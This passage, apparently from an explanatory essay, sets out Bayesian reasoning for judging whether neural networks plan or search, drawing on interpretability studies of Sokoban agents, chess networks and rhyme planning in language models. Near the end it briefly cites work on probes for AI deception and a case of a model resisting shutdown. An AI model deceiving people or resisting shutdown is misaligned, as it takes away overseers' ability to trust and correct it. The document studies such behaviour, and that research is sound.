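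To check whether the network represents these concepts, the researchers trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations at the square in question, while baseline probes used the raw observation of the board. The probes on the activations did far better than the baseline, and adding activations from the surrounding squares barely helped, so the network evidently stores its prediction about each square at that square.

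The baseline guards against a probe that computes the answer itself, but it is less useful for ruling out other mechanisms in the network. The activations at one square can depend on the whole board, while the baseline probe's input is one square, or nine at most. If the network matched board patterns to stored routes, a probe on its activations could therefore beat the baseline too.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network's plan might instead be a list of the actions to take in one step, two steps and so on up to ten. Probes for these actions beat their baseline by only a small margin, despite having 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes, and the researchers rejected this hypothesis. An investigator who had defined E as "a probe can read the next ten actions in order" would have recorded a negative result for the same network.

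To study how plans form, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those ticks. They interpret this as the agent refining its plan, as an iterative search would. But the predictions were scored against what the agent eventually did, so the scores would also rise in a network that settled gradually on a stored response.

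The evidence for evaluation consists of examples. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that worked. In other levels, the researchers made walls appear partway through, and the agent adapted its plans. These examples suggest that the network checks whether a route is feasible, but Bush and colleagues present them as qualitative evidence and don't report how often such corrections occur.

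The interventions provide firmer evidence. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long route for either the agent or a box. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route, which it normally avoids. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size.

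| Layer | Agent's route, trained vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, trained vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

### Why the success rates do not give a Bayes factor

In the third layer, the trained vectors succeeded 3.6 times as often as random ones for the agent's route and almost 20 times as often for the box's. Each ratio compares two kinds of vector in the same network, so it can't be used as a Bayes factor for search, which would compare networks that search with networks that don't. The ratios are good evidence of a causal effect, because they show that the direction of the push matters as well as its size. But a network that follows stored routes could produce the same contrast if it represented those routes along the directions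 the probes found.

Researchers would have to repeat the experiment on many searching and non-searching networks to get a Bayes factor. Suppose that 90% of searching networks and 45% of non-searching ones had success rates above 90% with trained vectors and below 40% with random ones. The Bayes factor for search would then be 2, whatever the ratio between the success rates. Under the earlier assumptions about how often goal-directed and noisy-policy systems search, the Bayes factor for H_G over H_N would be only 1.45.

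Multiplying the ratio over many levels would make the mistake worse, because each set of 200 levels contains 25 designs in eight orientations, and the researchers tested all of them on one network. The success rates of random probes also vary widely. For the agent's route in the third layer, the rates for five random probes had a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels.

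### From influence to selection

Bush and colleagues established that the agent's future actions can be decoded and that these representations affect what it does. Their examples also suggest that it evaluates alternatives. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further by examining the weights of another DRC network. They identified "path channels", grids of activations in which a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. Erasing the memory held in these 59 channels caused a 57.6% drop in the share of levels solved, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the difference is not just due to there being more path channels.

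The weights also show that the network builds its plans by extending paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and remove it. When two routes for a box remain, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains active. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes and removed the connections that cause this suppression, and both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence of a mechanism that selects between candidate plans, which a network that had only stored routes would have no obvious need for.

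Whether the mechanism counts as search still depends on what the investigator means by evaluating consequences. The network discards routes that run into obstacles, but its activations do not record how long a route is. It tends to choose shorter routes because they connect to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The finding is positive if E requires the network to rule out unworkable routes and choose among the rest, but negative if E requires it to compare the total lengths of complete routes.

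### Look-ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker network did not, so their results do not cover positions where the network computes a solution but plays a different move. They counted each side's turn as a move, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

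The researchers replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered board. Doing this in the tenth layer at the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect at any other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, averaged 0.55. The researchers also found a component that often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

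Together, these results are strong evidence of look-ahead, because the network both represents a future move and uses it. Jenner and colleagues note that they examined only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they suggest one might call search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work in both respects. Probes could predict the destination of the fifth move. They were much less accurate for the seventh, but still better than probes on a random network. To study alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two promising first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. Cruz concludes that the network considers several sequences of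 moves.

This is more than look-ahead along one line, but the network's probabilities must add up to one, so weakening one of two equally likely moves strengthens the other. A disruption that lowers one move's score by one unit on the log scale raises the other's probability from 0.50 to 0.73. Two separate pattern detectors, one for each line, would produce this result, and so would a search that scored each line and chose the better one. The result is about equally probable under both mechanisms, so its Bayes factor for search is close to 1. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

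### Planned and improvised rhymes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it completes a rhyming couplet, it could choose the rhyme at the last moment, or choose it early and write the line to lead up to it. Researchers at Anthropic tested this by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it followed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed along with the rhyme.

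Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, developed two criteria from this example. They apply them to the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's activations:

- **Future-token encoding:** the feature promotes a specific later token, which ranks among the top few when the researchers translate the feature into the model's vocabulary.
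- **Precursor influence:** suppressing the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the target, and removes the target from the output.

If a feature meets both criteria, they call it planning. If it encodes the target but affects the output only just before the target appears, they call it improvisation.

When they gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No group of features met both criteria. Features for speech sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", contributed to "habit", but those that promoted the word itself mattered only at the final token. Nainani and colleagues conclude that Gemma improvised its rhyme, whereas Haiku had planned ahead. Both models produced acceptable couplets, so the difference could be found only by examining their internals.

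Even Haiku's result does not establish search. Two candidate rhymes were active, and suppressing one led the model to use the other, but this does not show that Haiku compared the lines each rhyme would lead to.

More models count as planners under a different definition of planning. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models, including some from the Gemma 2 family. They added a vector to the activations at the end of the first line to push the model towards another family of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight". This changed the final rhyme in all of the models. But a model that improvised would also change its rhyme if it attended to the altered rhyme word when it reached the end of the second line.

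Their other test is therefore more informative. They took the second line by itself, removed its last word and had each model fill the gap. Even without the first line, every model produced a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have made the rhyme more likely. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal, but their target is a whole rhyme family, while Nainani and colleagues require a specific word.

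The position of the intervention matters too. Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models they tested. When they swapped in activations at the line break from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of completions. In the other models, the swap had almost no effect there but worked at the last word of the first line. A definition of E for rhymes therefore has to state the target, the position and the size of effect that counts.

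### When the test can't say

Some results fit neither planning nor improvisation. Nainani and colleagues label a case "can't say" when the target already appears in the prompt, because the feature might reflect attention to the prompt. They also use the label when suppression reduces the output to nonsense, because the target then disappears along with everything else. In one programming task, suppressing features for a minus sign left the model producing little but quotation marks. Of 60 programming tasks that Gemma solved, the researchers classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, which left 36 with neither label. They exclude the "can't say" cases from all their figures.

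In a Bayesian comparison, "can't say" is a third outcome with its own likelihood. Ignoring it is harmless only if it is equally probable with and without search. Suppose it occurs 60% of the time in both cases, and the test's error rates are unchanged in the remaining cases. A positive result then has a probability of 0.32 with search and 0.08 without. The ratio is still 4, so the Bayes factor for H_G is still 2.15, and "can't say" has a Bayes factor of 1.

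There is reason to expect the rates to differ. Suppose a language model moves the marker, and its prompt names the magenta balloon. If the model plans a route to the balloon, the target of its plan is already in the prompt, so the test will often return "can't say" for the kind of planning the investigator wants to detect. In the next table, the assumed probability of this outcome is 0.7 with search and 0.5 without. The error rates for cases with a verdict are the same as before.

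| Outcome | Probability with search | Probability without search | Bayes factor for H_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports search | 0.24 | 0.10 | 1.61 |
| Reports no search | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Can't say | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.19 |

An investigator who dropped the unclear cases would assign a positive result a Bayes factor of 2.15 rather than the correct 1.61, and would miss the slight support for H_G that an unclear result provides. If nonsense outputs were more common in networks without search, "can't say" could count against H_G instead. It is better to record the two reasons for the label as separate outcomes, because one may support H_G while the other counts against it.

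Investigators also have to set the rule for calling an output nonsense before the test. Nainani and colleagues suggest thresholds for repeated tokens and for perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Without a fixed rule, an investigator hoping to find planning could count a garbled output as a success whenever the target disappeared and discard it as nonsense whenever the target remained.

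## Setting the prior probability of search from architecture, training and scale

The worked example assumed that 60% of goal-directed networks and 10% of noisy-policy networks search. For a real network, an investigator has to estimate these probabilities, P(S | H_G) and P(S | H_N). Each is the probability that the network produces its actions by searching, given that the description in question fits those actions best. They are easy to confuse with the prior odds of H_G against H_N, which compare how likely each description is to be the better fit.

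A fact can affect the probability of search and the prior odds of H_G differently. If the investigator learns that the marker's network has only two layers and no memory, search becomes less likely under both hypotheses. This matters less for the prior odds, because a small network could still reach the balloon using stored responses. Learning that training rewarded only reaching balloons is a reason to raise the prior odds of H_G, but it does not by itself show whether the network searches.

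Much of the published evidence concerns neither quantity directly. It concerns the overall share of networks that search:

P(S) = P(S | H_G) × P(H_G) + P(S | H_N) × P(H_N)

With even prior odds, the worked example gives an overall probability of search of 0.35. But a survey finding that 35% of similar networks search would also fit a rate of 0.35 under both hypotheses, which gives a report of search a Bayes factor of 1. The same survey would fit rates of 0.7 under H_G and 0 under H_N, which give a Bayes factor of 3.1. The investigator still has to judge how the searching networks divide between H_G and H_N.

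### How many steps a network can chain

A search has to predict the result of one move before it can predict the result of the next, so its steps must happen in sequence. The architecture limits how long this sequence can be. Most language models are transformers, which produce each token by running their input through a fixed number of layers (a "forward pass"). He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes this computation wider but not deeper. To go deeper, the model has to write a token and read it back in, as it does when it reasons in writing (a "chain of thought").

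Researchers have proved that on some tasks, once the input is long enough, no transformer can beat guessing without the content of its chain of thought. One such task is multiplying a long sequence of elements from a particular 60-element group. Small transformers that wrote down the running product solved every length tested, up to 128 elements, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the written products. Models trained without a chain stayed accurate only up to a length that grew with the number of layers. The theorems apply to sufficiently long inputs, so an investigator cannot use them to determine how far a given network can look ahead on a given board.

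A transformer can perform more than one step of reasoning per layer. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) calculates that a transformer with L sufficiently wide layers can manage between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps in one pass, which is 3 or 4 steps for three layers and between 127 and 1,093 for eight. The number grows this fast because a layer can join chains of steps that earlier layers built.

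Trained networks often fall far short of this. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a graph with several equally long branches leading out from a centre. The model had to name the first node on the branch that ended at a given target, without writing any intermediate steps. Each model trained on branches of one length and received feedback only on its final answer. An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch learned to handle three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B handled five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with examples, reached seven.

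Training also limited what the models could do. Models trained on six-, seven- or eight-step problems never beat guessing, but models trained on five-step problems could sometimes solve these longer ones. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems handled at least 15 steps. An investigator should therefore ask whether training included easier versions of the task, as well as how many layers the network has.

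These figures measure how many steps a network can chain, not how often networks search. In the small transformer, attention concentrated on the links leading back from the target to the centre. Following a branch back from its end gives the right answer without comparing alternatives, so it would not count as S.

The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied shows how recurrence extends the limit. It runs its three layers three times before each move, for nine layer computations in sequence. It also carries its activations over to the next move, so standing still for five steps lets it continue for another 45 computations. An investigator who counted only the three layers would underestimate how far it could search. Recurrence may not be necessary for planning, though, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent built on a ResNet, which has a fixed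 sequence of layers.

If the architecture ruled out search altogether, P(S | H_G) and P(S | H_N) would both be 0. Any report of search would then be a false positive, so its Bayes factor would be 1. More often, the architecture rules out only long searches, but a network that looks three moves ahead before each move still counts as searching.

### Whether training rewards foresight

A network capable of search may never learn to do it if simpler rules earn the same reward. Sokoban gives a strong incentive to look ahead because mistakes can be irreversible. Bush and colleagues examined their agent at intervals over its first 50 million steps of training. When probes could read the agent's plans more accurately, it also gained more from being made to wait before moving. An early version of a network should therefore be given a lower prior probability of search than the finished one, even though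 the architecture and task are the same.

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied another task that seems to reward foresight. In their ForageWorld environment, an agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators in an arena of 96 by 96 squares, while seeing only 9 by 11 squares at a time. Food runs out locally, so remembering other patches helps. The agents had a recurrent network but no explicit model of the world. They explored in widening loops, then returned directly to patches they had found. A probe could decode an agent's position 50 to 100 steps into the past or future better than chance.

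The researchers describe this as planning-like behaviour that emerged without a world model. However, they had also trained these agents to report their current position. When they removed this objective, the probe's accuracy fell to chance, so the foraging reward alone had not produced a readable record of position. Performance also dropped in large arenas, but not in small ones. These results are therefore a poor guide to agents trained without the position-reporting objective.

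The probe results are also weak evidence of search for any agent. The researchers could decode the agent's future positions, but they did not alter those representations to see whether its route changed. An agent that knew where it was and had already settled on a patch could produce the same probe results without comparing routes. Replacing the recurrent network with one that had no memory made performance much worse, but an agent that sees so little of the arena needs memory whether or not it searches.

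Language models start with a weaker incentive to plan. In pre-training, a model predicts each token of an existing text, and the text supplies the correct token even if the model gets it wrong. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan, because a model that fails to prepare for a later word never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, the model does have to continue from its mistakes, so they expect this training to encourage planning more. Maar and colleagues found higher scores on their planning measures in models trained to follow instructions. But Nainani and colleagues found planning in Gemma-2-2B both with and without such training, and suggest that instruction training may refine the ability rather than create it.

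The amount of foresight a task requires probably affects the two search probabilities unequally. If a task can be solved only by searching, most networks that reach the goal in unfamiliar layouts will search, while networks that fail to learn the task may have only simple habits. P(S | H_G) would then be high and P(S | H_N) low. If habits are enough to reach the goal, the two probabilities will be closer together, and a report of search will be weaker evidence for H_G.

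### How planning changes with model size

Hanna and Ameisen provide some of the most detailed evidence on scale, from five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They define planning as having a representation of a later word that both causes the model to produce that word (forward planning) and shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning).

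In the main task, a model completes a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose correctly between "a" and "an", it has to anticipate "accountant". All five models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. When "an" was correct, only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote it more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always wrote "a". The smaller models seem to make this kind of mistake even when they can work out the coming word. In a similar task with "is" and "are", they could work out that one dog was left but wrote "there are 1 dog".

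The researchers then used transcoders, tools that break a network's computations into separate features, to find features for the planned word. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen correctly and multiplied them by five where it had failed. Removing the features made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, presumably because the models tend to output "a" anyway. Boosting random features did not help.

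Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a feature for "accountant" might promote "an" directly because the two words often occur together. They boosted the planning features while holding all the others fixed. The effect was much smaller than when the other features could change, so the planning features must work largely through other features, such as those for choosing an article. When the mid-sized models failed, they had far fewer planning features active than when they succeeded.

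Longer-range planning was rare. The largest model completed about 60% of couplets with a correct rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those for another rhyme, the model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from second lines written with and without the change, then had the altered model fill the gap. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both sets of lines, so it had not chosen the earlier words to lead up to that rhyme. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models did seem to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night".

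Maar and colleagues found an effect on "a" and "an" in much smaller models, including some with only a billion parameters. When they altered activations at the end of a question to favour a different answer, the article before the answer shifted accordingly in all 23 models. The two results are compatible because a weak influence from the planned word is enough to cause a measurable shift, but a model needs a stronger one to overcome its usual preference for "a" and reliably write "an".

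Ma and Rui's comparison of 14 models from three families shows that an investigator cannot set the probability of planning from a model's size alone. They measured how much better a probe predicted the coming rhyme from activations at the line break than from those at the next token. In the Gemma-3 family, this advantage rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest, and the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models also had a clear advantage. But only Gemma-3-27B often switched rhymes when the researchers swapped the activations at the line break. No other model switched more than 7% of the time, even when they swapped every layer at once. Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B, switched 2% of the time.

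In Gemma-3-27B, the researchers traced 90% of the effect to five attention heads, which move information between positions. They do not know why this model developed the mechanism and the others did not. Their intervention tests used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

An investigator who began by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then found one positive among 14 models, would estimate the rate at 2/16, or 12.5%, with a 95% range of about 2% to 32%. This range is too narrow, because models in the same family share much of their design and training. By Maar and colleagues' definition of planning, all 23 models would count, and the estimate would be 96%. The investigator has to use a rate for the same property that M refers to. None of these studies tested language models for search, so none gives a rate for S.

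How often a model searches may also vary between tasks. Nainani and colleagues found no clear rule for when Gemma-2-2B planned and when it improvised. An investigator should therefore set the prior probability of search separately for each kind of task.

### Simplicity and speed priors

An investigator can also use a simplicity prior, which gives less weight to more complicated explanations. Orseau and colleagues discuss giving a device a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits, and weighting an agent in the same way by the length of its goal. A 20-bit goal would then start with a weight of about one in a million. In their grid world, they instead gave four goals equal weight.

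If a device's prior probability depends only on the length of its description, the device can contain a planner. A single program, which Orseau and colleagues call an interpreter, can convert the description of any agent into an input-output rule. Every agent therefore has an equivalent device whose description is longer by at most the length of the interpreter. If the interpreter takes 100 bits, the device mixture gives any record at least 2^−100 times the probability that the agent mixture does, so the Bayes factor in favour of agents cannot exceed 2^100, however long the record is. Devices that contain planners search, so including them raises P(S | H_N).

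A speed prior reduces this problem by giving less weight to programs that take longer to run, so a device that contains a planner loses weight for the time it spends planning. But this creates the opposite problem, because the agent mixture loses no weight for its own planning. It finds the best actions with the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of an action from its immediate reward and the value of the situations it leads to. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent if every device can also be represented as one.

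To compensate, they suggest lowering the agent's weight, for example from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. A 20-bit goal then starts with a weight of about one in a trillion instead of one in a million. This correction is rough because it depends on the goal's length, not on how hard the goal is to plan for. "Reach the magenta balloon" would receive the same penalty in an open room as in an enormous maze. Penalising agents for their actual planning time would be more consistent, but harder to calculate.

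The same considerations could inform P(S | H_G). A table of best moves for the marker's 9,900 combinations of positions needs 19,800 bits, at two bits per move, and a short route-finding program would need far fewer. A simplicity prior would therefore favour search, while a speed prior would favour looking up the answer. But neither prior describes what models learn in training. In the branching graphs that Xu and colleagues used, a six-step strategy is the five-step one with one more repetition, so its description is hardly longer, but models learned the five-step task and failed completely on the six-step one. An investigator should give more weight to results from similar networks than to the length of a hypothetical program.

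### Which networks researchers choose to study

Results from similar networks make planning look more common than it is, because researchers usually look for it where they already suspect it. Bush and colleagues chose a type of agent that other researchers had found to behave as if it planned, and Jenner and colleagues chose chess puzzles that a weaker network could not solve. Both choices are sensible for showing that planning can occur.

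In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 networks search. Researchers study half of the networks that search, because their behaviour looks planned, and 5% of the 900 that don't. That gives them 50 searching networks and 45 others, so 53% of the networks they study search, compared with 10% of all networks. If their test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, it is positive for 40 of the searching networks and 9 of the others. If they publish only positive results, 82% of the networks in published cases search.

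An investigator who knew how strongly researchers favoured searching networks could correct for it. In this example, researchers were ten times as likely to study a searching network as a non-searching one, so dividing the odds of 50 to 45 by ten gives 5 to 45, which is the true rate of 10%. In practice, nobody knows this factor. Surveys that test a range of models and report negative results, as Ma and Rui did, are a better source, although Ma and Rui also chose a task in which planning seemed likely.

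It is also unclear which networks count as similar. For the marker's network, the relevant group could be all reinforcement-learning agents, only those trained on grids, or only those with the same number of layers. A narrower group is more relevant but contains fewer cases, and for most networks it contains none. An investigator should therefore state a range for each probability rather than a single figure.

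### From ranges to Bayes factors

Suppose the investigator puts P(S | H_G) between 0.3 and 0.8, and P(S | H_N) between 0.02 and 0.2. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate as before, a report of search has a likelihood of 0.2 + 0.6 × P(S | H) under each hypothesis. The Bayes factor rises with P(S | H_G) and falls with P(S | H_N), so it is lowest when P(S | H_G) = 0.3 and P(S | H_N) = 0.2, and highest when P(S | H_G) = 0.8 and P(S | H_N) = 0.02.

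| | P(S \| H_N) = 0.02 | P(S \| H_N) = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(S \| H_G) = 0.3 | 1.79 | 1.19 |
| P(S \| H_G) = 0.8 | 3.21 | 2.13 |

With even prior odds, the probability of H_G after a report of search is therefore between 0.54 and 0.76. For a report of no search, the Bayes factor is between 0.41 and 0.91.

The full range may be too wide, because the two probabilities tend to move together. A deep recurrent network trained on a demanding task is more likely to search under either hypothesis, so reasonable values might be 0.8 if it is goal-directed and 0.2 if it is a noisy policy. For a shallow network, they might be 0.3 and 0.02. If these are the only realistic combinations, the Bayes factor for a report of search lies between 1.79 and 2.13, so the choice between them hardly matters. The choice matters more for a report of no search, which has a Bayes factor of 0.47 for the deep network and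 0.79 for the shallow one, because failing to find search is more informative in a network that could easily have learned it.

An investigator who wants a single Bayes factor can average the probability of search over each range. Each likelihood is linear in that probability, so only its average matters. Weighting both ends of each range equally gives averages of 0.55 and 0.11, and a Bayes factor of 1.99. The range is still worth publishing, because readers may disagree about the weights.

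Uncertainty about the prior odds can easily matter more than uncertainty about the Bayes factor. If reasonable people could start anywhere from 3 to 1 against H_G to 3 to 1 in favour, the probability of H_G after a report of search would range from 0.28 to 0.91. Most of that spread comes from the prior odds, which vary by a factor of 9, while the Bayes factors in the table vary by a factor of only 2.7.

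## Measuring how often the tools report search when it is present and when it is absent

The Bayes factors so far have mostly used a made-up sensitivity of 0.8 and a made-up false-positive rate of 0.2 for the test. To measure the real rates, an investigator needs networks whose mechanism is already known. The investigator first fixes every detail of the test, including the probe, the intervention, the threshold and the rule for unclear cases, then runs it on a group of networks that search and a group of null networks, which do not. The share of searching networks that test positive estimates the sensitivity, and the share of null networks that test positive estimates the false-positive rate. The investigator tests the network in question only after estimating both rates.

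The test has to be the same for every network. If researchers spend weeks tuning a probe on the marker's network but use default settings on the null networks, they will underestimate how often that much tuning produces a false positive.

### A precedent from brain imaging

Neuroscientists face a similar problem, because they often infer that a person was using a mental process from activity in a brain region that earlier studies linked to it. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this reverse inference. It is not logically valid, because the region may also be active during other processes, but it can still provide evidence, and Poldrack used Bayes' rule to work out how much.

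For example, Poldrack searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in a 20-millimetre cube in Broca's area, a brain region associated with language.

| | Language studies | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 19.1% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others, which gives a Bayes factor of 2.3 for language. This would raise a prior probability of 0.50 to 0.69, and one of 0.10 to 0.20. Most of the comparisons with activity in the region were not about language, because the database contains far more studies of other things, but activity still favours language.

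The Bayes factor also fell from 4.5 with a 4-millimetre cube to 1.7 with a 40-millimetre cube, because activity in the larger region was less specific to language. Poldrack also warns that the database's categories are coarse and asks whether bias in which studies it includes could distort the estimates. Interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can build networks with and without the mechanism they want to detect.

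### What random networks can rule out

The easiest null network to make is one with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for routinely comparing findings against such networks. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis at the time did not correct for the number of brain regions tested, so it found regions that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs.

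The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model. The researchers gave 300 film-review sentences to a copy with random weights, which could not have learned anything about sentiment. Some components of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they expect that doing so would remove the correlations. They consider it a harder problem when an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a random network.

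Their test addresses this problem by running the same method on B randomised networks. If k of them score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). The researchers applied it to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each:

- Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer differed significantly from the randomised networks. The effect size relative to those networks did grow in the later layers.
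- Probes for parts of speech beat the randomised networks only in BERT's middle layers, and by much less than they beat guessing.
- Probes for the location of named places in Pythia-160m, another language model, already explained about 45% of the variation at the first layer, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. In the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above versions that kept its word embeddings but had random weights elsewhere.

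Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input, already contain much of this information, and random layers preserve most of it. If we compare with guessing, we therefore credit the network for information that was in its input.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found the same problem with sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained these on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. A language model described each feature, and they scored the description by how well it identified the text that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every word, and the scores fell almost to chance. High scores therefore require some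 structure in the input but not a trained network.

Heap and colleagues did separate the trained models from the randomised ones with another measure, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the randomised models tended to respond to only one or a few. They also cite work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A false-positive rate measured on text may therefore not apply to board games, or to the marker's grid.

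Random weights are a weak null for comparing H_G and H_N, even when a test passes. Testing against them shows whether training made a difference, which is hardly in doubt for a network that has learned to reach balloons. Jenner and colleagues' chess probe did far better on the trained network than on a random one, but a trained network that recognised patterns without searching might have scored just as well.

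Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and is positive for 1% of random networks but 30% of trained networks that rely on heuristics (rules of thumb). Based on the rate for random networks, a positive result is 90 times as probable with search as without, but the correct ratio for a trained network is 3. If 60% of goal-directed networks and 10% of noisy-policy networks search, as assumed earlier, a positive result from a trained network gives a Bayes factor for H_G of 1.83, rather than the 5.49 calculated from the random-network rate.

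### Null networks that succeed by heuristics

The relevant null network is one that behaves well without searching. One example is the models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, which Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. On popular datasets, these models could often answer correctly when they saw only one of the two sentences. A model that sees only one sentence can't be comparing it with the other, so it would make a reliable null for a test meant to detect comparison.

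Researchers could build nulls for the marker in the same way, by withholding information that a search would need. A network that receives only the adjacent squares and the direction of the balloon can't compare complete routes through the maze. Researchers could also train a shallow network without memory to copy the moves of the marker's network. It would behave much the same but have too few steps of computation for a long search. In both cases, they would have to check that the null network reaches the balloon about as often as the marker's network, and use only the mazes where it does.

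A test's false-positive rate may depend on which heuristic a network uses instead of search. Suppose a test is positive for 5% of wall-following networks and 40% of networks that store a response for each position of the balloon. If three-quarters of non-searching networks follow walls and the rest store responses, the overall false-positive rate is 14%, but if a quarter follow walls, it is 31%. An investigator who can't estimate these proportions should report a separate Bayes factor for each kind of non-searching network.

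In *Position*, a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to probes for deception. They built test sets containing only honest examples that shared surface features with deceptive text, so every example a probe flagged was a false positive. They also criticise experiments that lack controls for simpler explanations. In one case, researchers explained a model's resistance to shutdown as self-preservation, but a later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task.

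### Networks with built-in search

Researchers can measure sensitivity on networks that search by design, such as TreeQN. *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers* (2024) proves that a transformer can run standard search algorithms if it applies the same layers repeatedly. Its designs use 17 layers for Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network of points, and 15 layers for depth-first search, which follows one route until it fails and then backs up. Of the two, only Dijkstra's algorithm compares the lengths of partial routes, so a test for route scores could detect it and miss depth-first search.

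*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a two-layer transformer that performs depth-first search and analyses how training can produce one. It also gives designs in which a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead. That is 2 steps for three layers and 33 for eight. An investigator could use these designs at different depths to check whether a test that detects short searches also detects long ones.

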